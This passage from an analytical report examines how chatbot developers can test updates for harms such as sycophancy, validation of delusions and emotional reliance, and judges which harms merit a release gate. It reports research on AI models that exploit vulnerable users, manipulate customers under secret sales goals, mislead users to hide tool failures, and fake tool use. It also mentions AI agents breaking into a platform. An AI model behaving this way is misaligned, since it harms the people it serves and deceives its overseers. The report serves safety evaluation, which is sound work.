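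Later surveys also work badly when the user never discovers the mistake. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users who had acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, and a man convinced that he is a prophet would presumably tell a survey that ChatGPT had changed his life for the better. Questions about sleep, money, work and contact with friends would be more informative than questions about the chatbot, but even these could mislead, because people in a manic episode often feel wonderful. Surveys of users also leave out other people who are affected, such as the sister who received the email.

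A three-week wait would have been practical for GPT-4o, whose major updates came about ten weeks apart on average. It would be harder to justify for a small fix to the system prompt, or for a company that replaces its models every few weeks.

### Holding some users back

Some harms take longer to appear than any company will wait before a launch. To detect them, a company can use a holdout group, a small random share of users who stay on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. A company with 500 million weekly users could hold back 1% and have 5 million people for comparison. After six months, it could check whether people on the new version had become more dependent on the model, or had dropped more of their other activities, than people in the holdout group.

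The result would come too late for the release decision, because the other 99% of users would already have had the new version for six months. It would also be hard to interpret if the company had released three more updates in that time. Withholding those updates from the holdout group would mean testing four updates at once, and including them would mean the group was no longer a holdout. People in the group would also miss improvements. If the new version were better at recognising a suicidal user, it would be hard to defend keeping 5 million people on the old one for research.

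Holdouts are more useful for learning which early warnings to trust. After a dozen updates, a company might find that the updates with higher flattery scores before launch were followed by lower social satisfaction six months later. It would then have a reason to take the flattery score seriously in its next release decision. If the two were unrelated, it would know that the flattery was annoying but fairly harmless. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

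A holdout cannot reveal a harm that both versions share. If every version of a chatbot makes people slightly lonelier, the groups will look the same. Detecting that harm requires a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot at all, as in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann. That comparison matters more for deciding whether a chatbot is good for people than for deciding whether to replace one version with the next.

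### Harms nobody has named

Graders, guardrails and surveys cover only the faults that someone has thought to check for. OpenAI began measuring sycophancy in its A/B tests after HH had made the problem widely known, and a different fault that nobody was measuring could have passed the GPT-5 tests as sycophancy had passed HH's.

One partial remedy is to look for changes in conversations before deciding what they mean. After classifying conversations, Sharma and colleagues had a language model summarise them and grouped similar summaries into clusters. They were looking for users who treated Claude as an authority, but one cluster contained users who made Claude call them "Master" and act as a servant, a pattern for which nobody had written a category. A company could cluster conversations from both halves of an A/B test the same way and investigate any pattern that was more common with the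 new version.

The clusters would still depend on earlier choices. Sharma and colleagues' software first filtered out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and this removed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of the problems they were studying. The summaries sometimes misdescribed the conversations. A new pattern may also be good, bad or neither, so someone with experience has to read examples and judge it, much as OpenAI's testers judged HH by talking to it.

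## Whether testing can find harm in rare conversations

People in crisis write a tiny share of the messages a chatbot receives. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that share for ChatGPT in October of that year. The last column of the table applies the estimates to 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, out of 800 million |
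|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the figures might change significantly as its methods improved. Some users appear in more than one row. The two figures for suicide measure different things. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

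The estimates count people who show signs of trouble, whether or not the model replied badly. They also leave out people harmed in conversations that look ordinary, such as the woman with the furious email.

When a condition is this rare, small detector errors can badly distort its measured rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 70 of 100,000 users had such signs, it would catch 63 of them and flag 999 other people. A company that counted the flags would report a rate of 1.06%, about 15 times the true one. OpenAI acknowledged this problem but did not give its detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far off its 0.07% figure might be.

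The model's replies are also hard to judge. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

### How many users an A/B test needs

Suppose a company runs an A/B test with 100,000 users in each group, so that each group includes about 70 people with signs of psychosis or mania. One in ten of them comes to harm with the old version, for instance by acting on a delusion that the model encouraged, and one in five with the new version. The company would expect 7 cases with the old version and 14 with the new one. Chance alone produces a gap that large 10% to 20% of the time, depending on the statistical test. The usual standard is 5%, so the result would not be significant, and a version that doubled the harm could easily pass.

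To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the company would need about 336,000 users in each group. It would then expect about 24 cases of harm in one group and 47 in the other. Identifying the vulnerable users beforehand and comparing only them would help little, because the company would still need about 284,000 users in each group to find enough vulnerable ones. Detecting a smaller increase, such as a rise from 10% to 12% in the rate of harm among vulnerable users, would take about 6.2 million users in each group.

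ChatGPT has enough users for any of these tests. For a chatbot with a million users, the first test would require giving the new version to a third of them.

A larger test does not solve the ethical problem, though. Suppose the harm were much rarer, and only one in 1,000 vulnerable users suffered it with the old version. Detecting a doubling would then take about 34 million users in each group, and the new version would again have harmed about 24 extra people by the end of the test. That number stays the same however rare the harm is, because the test needs that many extra cases to tell a doubling from chance. A company might accept 24 extra people regretting a message they sent, but an A/B test that needs 24 extra suicides is not an acceptable way to protect users.

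To count cases of the harm, the company also needs a grader to look for it in the conversations. If that grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 unaffected users, it adds about 34 false cases to each group of 336,000. The company would then count about 57 cases in one group and 81 in the other, and its chance of detecting the doubling would fall from 80% to about 50%.

Finding harm in rare conversations by grading random replies requires a much larger sample than measuring sycophancy does. A sample of 6,000 replies per group is enough to rule out a one-point rise in flattery. Based on OpenAI's estimates, however, each group would include, on average, fewer than one reply to a message with signs of psychosis or mania.

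### What a clean result rules out

A company may run thousands of test conversations before release and find no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 30,000 conversations, that chance is about 5%. So after 30,000 conversations without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so 1,000 conversations without a failure exclude only rates above 0.3%.

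A company can run 30,000 automated trials cheaply, but the trials have to be independent. If it writes 100 conversations and runs each of them 300 times, it learns little about any other conversations. The grader also has to notice failures. If it misses half of them, the company needs 60,000 trials with no detected failures to reach the same conclusion.

Even a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 can hide serious harm. About 1 in 10,000 ChatGPT messages show signs of psychosis or mania, so a model that mishandled all of them and nothing else would have a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 30,000 messages would contain about three such messages.

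The overall failure rate is the share of messages that come from people in crisis multiplied by the share of those messages that the model mishandles. A company can estimate the first share from ordinary traffic and the second by testing only on crisis conversations. If the model handles 300 of these without a failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the model mishandles fewer than 1%. But the 300 have to be typical of real crisis conversations, including those that the company's detector misses.

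### How many people an average can hide

An A/B test can also show a rise in average satisfaction while a large minority of users become less satisfied. Each user tries only one version, so nobody knows how the same person would have reacted to the other. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) calculates how large that minority could be.

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with the old version and 65% with the new one. Both columns below fit those results exactly.

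| Users who would be satisfied with... | If nobody is worse off | If as many as possible are worse off |
|---|---|---|
| both versions | 60% | 25% |
| only the new version | 5% | 40% |
| only the old version | 0% | 35% |
| neither version | 35% | 0% |

With 60% of users satisfied with the old version and 65% with the new one, the share who are worse off could be anywhere from 0% to 35%. The upper limit is 35% because that is the share dissatisfied with the new version, and all of them might have been satisfied with the old one. Adding users makes the two satisfaction rates more precise but does not narrow this range.

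Knowing more about the users can narrow this range. Suppose satisfaction falls from 70% to 50% among the 10% of users who ask for personal advice and rises among everyone else. At least a fifth of the advice-seekers, or 2% of all users, must then be worse off, even if the overall average rises. Kallus shows that the range shrinks as the company divides users by more characteristics that predict their reactions.

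The 35% is possible, but the true figure is probably far lower in most updates. If the company measures satisfaction rather than something else, such as sleep, the calculation also counts a user who enjoys being misled as better off.

### Training that singles out a few users

A model can learn to treat a small group badly while treating everyone else well. Williams and colleagues showed this in 2024 with the simulated therapy users described earlier, 2% of whom rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in to temptation.

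The model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training. Giving everyone sound advice would have pleased 98% of these users, but a model could please all of them by identifying the vulnerable users and answering them differently. Training the model to please users therefore rewarded it for identifying the vulnerable ones.

The standard sycophancy and toxicity tests probably missed the change because they contained no conversations with the kind of user the model had learned to exploit. A language model that read the therapy conversations could usually recognise the harm.

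Two attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it raised the model's test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The team also tried removing conversations that another model judged harmful. This often helped, but it made things worse when the model had to book tickets with a faulty tool. Instead of telling users that the booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the model learned to talk them out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

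Later work suggests that the harm stays rare only if the model can tell who is vulnerable. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of such users from 0% to 50%, then showed the model 500 Reddit posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Before training, the model told 34% of these people that they were not at fault. That figure rose by three or four percentage points for every ten points of training users who wanted this reassurance.

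The model had no information about which users wanted validation, so it became more lenient with everybody. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The model's endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. When Zhang and colleagues included each user's wish in the training input, the model became more lenient mostly with users who wanted validation and stricter with the others. Standard sycophancy tests again showed almost no change in the lenient models.

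Leniency toward everyone is easier to detect. If the pattern held when only 2% of users sought validation, endorsement would rise by less than one percentage point. A company could still detect that increase by grading roughly 45,000 to 90,000 replies about personal disputes from each group. A model that flatters only a few people is much harder to catch, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has plenty of information to identify them.

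Some commercial models will exploit a vulnerable person without any such training if a business gives them a sales goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants with secret sales goals. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way.

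Their method would also be useful for testing chatbot updates. The team wrote pairs of messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now", and compared the replies. A company could vary signs of loneliness, mania or dependence in the same way to find out whether a new version treats vulnerable people worse, without waiting for them to turn up in an A/B test. But the company would have to think of the right signs. When Jiang and colleagues trained software to spot exploitative replies, it did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from its training.

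### Hard test sets drawn from real traffic

A company can collect rare conversations and test each new model on them instead of waiting for them to occur. Telling a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 200 relevant conversations per model, compared with 336,000 users per group in the A/B test, and exposes nobody to the new version. However, this method measures only what the model writes, not what happens to the person who reads it.

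OpenAI added two such tests in October 2025, one for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania and one for emotional reliance. Neither test existed when OpenAI released the 15 August version of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), that version gave acceptable replies in 27.3% of the mental health conversations and 50.7% of the emotional reliance ones. The 3 October version gave acceptable replies in 92.6% and 97.6%, respectively.

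OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the August score does not mean that GPT-5 failed nearly three-quarters of the people who came to it in distress. The addendum says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning. It adds that its tests for users under 18 focus on difficult cases and should not be read as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in typical use.

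Testing a model on conversations chosen because an earlier model failed them also makes the new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each mishandle a random 1% of crisis conversations. If the company builds its test from the first model's failures, the second will get about 99% of them right, although it is no safer than the first.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) encountered this effect in real transcripts in *DelusionEval*. They collected conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and selected passages in which the chatbot had behaved badly. The rate of delusional behaviour was 86% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o, and 50% when the team gave GPT-4o the same conversations again. Some of the original replies came from other models, so the comparison is not exact, but the team expected a drop because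 it had chosen the passages for their bad replies.

Judging by OpenAI's figures, hard tests can exaggerate progress. On the mental health test, the rate of bad replies fell by about 90% between August and October, while OpenAI estimated that it fell by 65% in difficult mental health conversations with real users. For emotional reliance, the rate fell by 95% on the test and about 80% in real use. For suicide and self-harm, it fell by 61% on the test and 65% in real use. The rate fell both on the tests and in real use in all three areas, but a company that used the test results to predict the number of people harmed would have been too optimistic about two of them.

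Sets of hard test conversations are still the most practical way to check for a known and serious failure. The GPT-6 Astra card describes sets of conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is clear only from the conversation as a whole. Few such conversations would turn up in a random sample. OpenAI reports that Astra did significantly better than its predecessor on all of these sets.

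### Replaying ordinary conversations

Hard sets can be poor at predicting whether a failure will become more or less common after release. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 experiment on vulnerable users, have since tested an alternative at OpenAI, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. Graders counted how often the new replies contained misbehavior, which gave a predicted rate. After the release, the team checked these predictions against real traffic.

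OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. The hard prompts OpenAI was using for launch decisions predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance. That comparison covers a few dozen cases at most, but it should worry anyone who relies on hard prompts alone.

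The replay's predictions of actual rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Its worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. The team attributed most of the largest errors to technical differences between the replay and the live product, which it expects to fix. Across all 20 behaviours, the replay was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, but it was more accurate for behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

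OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. About 1 in 10,000 messages show signs of psychosis or mania, so once a model handles more than 95% of those well, its remaining failures are too rare for the replays to measure. ChatGPT has so many users that those failures could still affect a lot of people.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest including more risky conversations in the sample and correcting for this when estimating the overall rate. If crisis messages make up 1% of the sample instead of 0.01%, the company has 100 times as many to examine and divides their weight by 100 in the estimate. This would combine the realism of ordinary traffic with the efficiency of a hard set. It would still miss people whose distress the detector did not recognise. The replay also left out temporary chats and users who had not allowed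 OpenAI to use their data, and people may well prefer those settings for their most private conversations.

### Long conversations

Having a new model rewrite one reply in an old conversation cannot show how it would draw somebody in over several weeks, because the user's earlier messages were responses to the old model. But safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged this and gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

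Moore and colleagues measured the effect of context length by giving models more of the original conversation before each test message. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the usual context of up to 20 messages, and in 41.1% with another 350 earlier messages. A company that tested only with the shorter context would have underestimated the failure rate by more than a quarter.

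Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in about 50% of its replies, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 16% for the later GPT-5.4. A company therefore cannot assume that a generally more capable model is safer for these users. The tests are also hard to scale up. All the conversations came from 18 people, and the software that graded the replies had agreed with human judgements only 78% of the time. Moore and colleagues also replayed the original transcript at every step, so the tests did not show how a model's own earlier replies would have changed the rest of the conversation.

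Simulated users solve that last problem because they can respond to the new model, and they also let researchers change one thing at a time. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 invented people in conversations of 16 turns. In one version, a user is mildly distressed for eight turns and moderately distressed for two before talk of harm begins, while in another those numbers are reversed. Researchers can compare the two to see whether a model responds worse when distress builds slowly. *SimAI* (2026) ran long conversations between three commercial models and 42 simulated vulnerable users, and found failures like those psychologists had found by playing such users themselves.

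Nobody has shown that results from simulated patients match what happens with real ones. *VERA-MH* (2026), a project that tests how chatbots handle mental health, notes that it is unclear what simulated conversations should be compared with to judge whether they are realistic. Therapy transcripts are a poor standard because people talk more directly to chatbots than to therapists.

Evidence from less sensitive subjects suggests that simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people asking an AI agent to carry out tasks with 31 language models playing such users. The simulated users were more cooperative, showed less frustration and gave more positive feedback. If simulated people in crisis have the same fault, a model could pass a test because the simulated person would have calmed down whatever the model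 said. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, which shows that the model can fail that way.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Statistical methods can estimate the risk of a failure that no test has yet produced. A language model may answer the same message differently each time, so a message that gets a safe reply in one test may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance for every message in a test set, then look at how the highest chance grows as the set gets larger.

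To see how the forecast works, suppose the riskiest of 100 messages has a 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) chance of getting a dangerous reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The tenfold increase in messages has multiplied the exponent by 0.6, from −5 to −3. Jones and colleagues found that this factor tends to stay roughly constant for the riskiest messages, so the riskiest of 10,000 should have a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁰⁸, or 8%. The company would have a warning that some users will probably get dangerous replies, even though its 1,000 tests may have produced none.

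The experiments used 900 messages to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a likely one, but not to enforce a strict limit on the failure rate. About a third of the forecasts in the main experiments were too low, which would give a developer false confidence.

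Another method needs fewer samples when the company already knows which message it is worried about. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful replies much more often. The researchers then calculate how likely the real model is to write each of those replies, and weight them accordingly. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would probably have contained no harmful reply.

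These methods give a failure rate only for a defined set of messages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that red teaming finds failures without showing how common they are, because testers choose prompts likely to cause them. Their own method produces probabilities, but these are for faults such as endless repetition in response to artificially generated prompts. They say the results are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the faults occur in real use.

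Forecasting also works best for harm that a grader can recognise in a single reply. Jones and colleagues often checked for a specific sentence or keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. But a keyword can't identify the reply that convinces someone his neighbours are sending him messages. A company could instead have a grader judge whole conversations, but it would need to run each conversation many times, and the grader's false alarms could easily outnumber the real failures.

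Jones and colleagues also assumed that people would send the same mix of messages after release as in the tests. That assumption is reasonable for a small update to a model that people use for homework and recipes. It is less safe for a model that encourages delusions, because its replies change what the user writes next. Someone who gets a sympathetic answer about number plates may come back with a theory about the whole street. A forecast based on conversations with the old model would include few messages like that.

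## Which behaviours would qualify for a hard gate

A company that can detect a harm still has to decide whether it is bad enough to stop a release. OpenAI has published criteria for a similar decision about catastrophic risks. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability, and holds back models that have too much of it until it has built safeguards, only if the risk meets five criteria:

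- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
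- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI promised at the time not to release any model it rated above "medium" risk. Under that promise, a model rated above "medium" for persuasion would have failed a hard gate.

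The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI wrote that these risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but it did not go through each of the five criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where AI-generated content came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists the measures that would address persuasion instead: the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also kept a second list of risks that do not yet meet the criteria but deserve research. It moved nuclear weapons onto that list but did not include persuasion.

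Experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said it ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to a child than to the average adult. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it was reasonable, saying that manipulation is hard to test for before release and is a more ambiguous danger than help with a chemical weapon. Persuasion can also do good, since researchers have found that talking to a chatbot can lead people to question conspiracy theories.

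OpenAI announced the change ten days before it released HH. The timing looks bad, but a gate on persuasion would probably not have stopped HH, because a persuasion test checks whether a model can change people's minds, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with them. The framework also covers an incremental update only if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly, and HH's problem was its personality.

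OpenAI does not appear to have changed the five criteria since. In May 2026, it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). That August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further, but gave no new criteria. In September it was still using the framework to classify its Astra model's hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

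The Model Spec has changed more. Under the October 2026 version, users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because they seem to want to hear it, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. This rule against sycophancy is sensible, but OpenAI says its current models do not fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A description of how a model should behave also does not block the release of one that behaves differently.

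### Judging sycophancy and emotional reliance by the five criteria

Both behaviours have a plausible path to serious harm. A man might tell the chatbot that he has stopped taking his medication, be congratulated, and end up in hospital a week later. The path is longer for emotional reliance. A lonely person might talk to the chatbot instead of friends, lose touch with them, and have nobody to call when things get worse. These examples do not show how often such harm occurs, but the criterion requires only a plausible path.

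Whether sycophancy is severe enough depends on how one adds up the harm. OpenAI does not say over what period it would count deaths and injuries, or whether they must come from one event. It estimates that roughly 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model gravely injured one in 200 of them, that would be 2,800 people, which is enough to meet the severity criterion. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it could be far lower. Emotional reliance mostly fails this criterion, because loneliness is neither death nor grave injury, however many people suffer it.

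Sycophancy is measurable in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI was measuring it within months of HH. But the criterion calls for a test of a capability, and every chatbot is capable of flattery. The relevant measure is how often it flatters people without being asked, which researchers call a propensity. The criterion also requires the test to closely track the potential for severe harm. Nobody has shown that more people end up in hospital when a model's sycophancy score is twice as high. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance have the same gap, since they grade the model's replies and not what happens to the user.

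The "net new" criterion can be argued either way. Sycophancy probably passes, because OpenAI's wording allows for differences of scale and cost. Friends have always flattered each other, and fortune-tellers encouraged delusions long before 2021, but nobody could have given hundreds of millions of people a private source of flattery at any hour for almost nothing. Emotional reliance is less clear, because people were already falling in love with Replika's chatbots in 2020. OpenAI's wording also refers to harm by a particular "threat actor", and in these cases there isn't one.

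Both behaviours meet the last criterion, irremediability, least well. The sisters can make up, and the company can restore an older model. A suicide is irremediable for the person and the family, but OpenAI could prevent further deaths by withdrawing the model, so the outcome as a whole probably does not count as irremediable. Emotional reliance develops over weeks or months, but it may be harder to undo than it looks because withdrawing a model can distress the people who depend on it, as the #keep4o protests showed.

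OpenAI could reasonably reply that its criteria are supposed to exclude these behaviours. It set the bar high so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and it says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. A committee that reviews risks such as engineered pandemics probably should not also decide whether a chatbot is too agreeable. But in April 2025 OpenAI had no separate gate, with a lower bar, for a model that treated ordinary users badly.

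Two of the five criteria would cause problems if a company copied them to build that lower gate. The first is measurability. A rule that covers only measurable harms would have excluded sycophancy before OpenAI had a test for it. Such a rule also gives companies a reason not to build tests.

The second is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Slow harms are less worrying if somebody will notice and correct them, but people do not report a harm they enjoy, and GG stayed in place for months. Slowness may therefore be a reason to worry more about rewarded harm.

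### How other frameworks treat manipulation

Three later documents do cover manipulation. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a level for harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) added in September 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act.

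| Framework | What counts as harmful manipulation | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strategic distortion of behaviour, such as influence operations and election interference | No published risk levels; OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better |
| Google | Misuse of a model that can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm | Early warning tests; a model that reaches the level needs a safety case and internal approval |
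| European Commission | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Measurable risk tiers; no release unless the developer judges the risk acceptable |

(A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.)

None of the three would clearly have caught HH. They are mainly about somebody using a model to push people toward a goal, such as a government trying to swing an election, and no such user was behind HH's behaviour.

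OpenAI's newer framework also has a lower threshold for severe harm, but it may be even harder for sycophancy to meet. Severe harm includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". If a model contributed to 200 suicides in 200 separate conversations, no single incident would come close to 50 deaths. The definition allows for other kinds of severe harm but does not say how to count them.

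Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for manipulative models, partly because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. This argument may be right for propaganda, which journalists and opponents can expose, but it is less convincing for private conversations that nobody else reads.

Google has at least shown that manipulation can be measured. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. In some, a model tried to influence simulated investments, and in others, people's preferences for dietary supplements. The researchers recorded how often the model succeeded and used manipulative tactics, both with and without instructions to manipulate people. The measurements without those instructions are the relevant ones for a chat update. However, success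 on one subject did not predict success on another, so a company would need a separate test for each subject it cared about. King also warns that these laboratory studies do not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

The EU code is the strictest of the three. Every company that signs it must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and set measurable tiers for each. A company may use other criteria only for risks outside those four. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation, although it wrote its framework partly to satisfy the code. The published document is a summary, so the full version that regulators receive may contain these tiers.

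The European Commission also comes closer than OpenAI or Google to covering sycophancy itself. Companies that sign its code of practice must consider risks to public mental health when they list further risks. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if the harm is fast or irreversible, but it doesn't have to be either. However, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and sycophancy isn't. Williams and colleagues, for example, taught a small model to exploit vulnerable users.

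Separately from the code, the AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright, and this ban is a hard gate with legal force. It applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, but the threshold is high and partly subjective, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Recital 29* explains that the ban can also cover techniques that people know about but cannot resist. That could matter for someone who knows a chatbot flatters him but believes the flattery anyway. Cohen (2023) thought the draft law was badly designed for manipulative AI, although it targeted the right two features, hidden influence and the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

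### Tests that fit the harms better

The arguments for and against a gate suggest different tests from OpenAI's. One is how badly the behaviour could hurt the person it hurts most, rather than how many people it hurts in total. A gate is most useful when a harm might be much worse than it looks, and an average hides that possibility. Another test is whether the company could undo the harm by restoring an older model, or the user could undo it by, for example, apologising to a sister.

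A third test is whether feedback would correct the behaviour. If it would, a staged release may be enough. A further test, drawn from the argument for user choice, is whether the people affected know what they are accepting and have sound enough judgement for their consent to count.

The company also needs a test that gives a clear enough answer before launch. This requirement is weaker than OpenAI's, because the test does not have to track deaths or injuries. The first four requirements help a company decide whether a behaviour deserves a gate, while this one helps it decide what kind of gate it can have, so a harm that is hard to measure is not excluded from the start.

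The table applies these tests to five behaviours. The entries are judgements, and some of them rest on thin evidence.

| Behaviour | Worst effect on one person | Can anyone undo it? | Would feedback correct it? | Can users consent? | Is there a usable test? | Hard gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild flattery | Usually small | Mostly | Partly; people mock it when it is blatant | Mostly | Yes | No, weigh it |
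| Validation of delusions | Hospital or death | Often not | No; the user may be delighted | Not while the delusion lasts | Yes, though clinicians often disagree | Yes |
| Help with self-harm | Death | No | Rarely | Doubtful in a crisis, and not for minors | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional reliance | Usually moderate, sometimes severe | Slowly | No; it increases use | Partly | Only for the model's replies | Only against a clear worsening |
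| Covert manipulation | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal | No; the user does not notice | No | Partly | Yes, if it works against the user |

Helping users harm themselves is the easiest behaviour to justify gating. The damage is permanent, graders can usually recognise when a response gives a method or encourages the act, and OpenAI already tests for it. But every current model would probably fail sometimes in a large enough set of hard conversations, so allowing no failures would block them all, including any that were safer than the model already in use.

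Mild flattery and validation of delusions may come from the same tendency in the model to agree with users. Telling a cook that his soup sounds wonderful is harmless, but the same tendency could lead the model to help the student decode messages he believes are hidden in number plates. A gate on the overall flattery score would block models for harmless praise, and it could pass one that was restrained with most people but agreed with the few who were ill. The gate should instead apply to conversations in which the user shows signs of delusion.

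The furious email falls between the two. Three of the tests favour a gate, because a family quarrel can do lasting damage, the woman liked the answer, and her sister never consented. But a grader sees only the woman's side of the quarrel, and a rule against supporting angry people would also stop the model from supporting someone who had good reason to be angry. Until someone builds a better test for this harm, it makes more sense to give it a fairly heavy weight than to gate on it.

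Emotional reliance is the hardest of the five behaviours to decide on. Some people who depend on a chatbot are worse off for it, while others say it helped them through a bad year. A strict limit might push a company to make its model cold, which would hurt the people it helps. Covert manipulation is easier to decide on because users gain nothing from it, so a company could train it away without removing anything they want. For example, an airline customer who is steered from a refund to a smaller voucher loses money.

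### Four forms of gate

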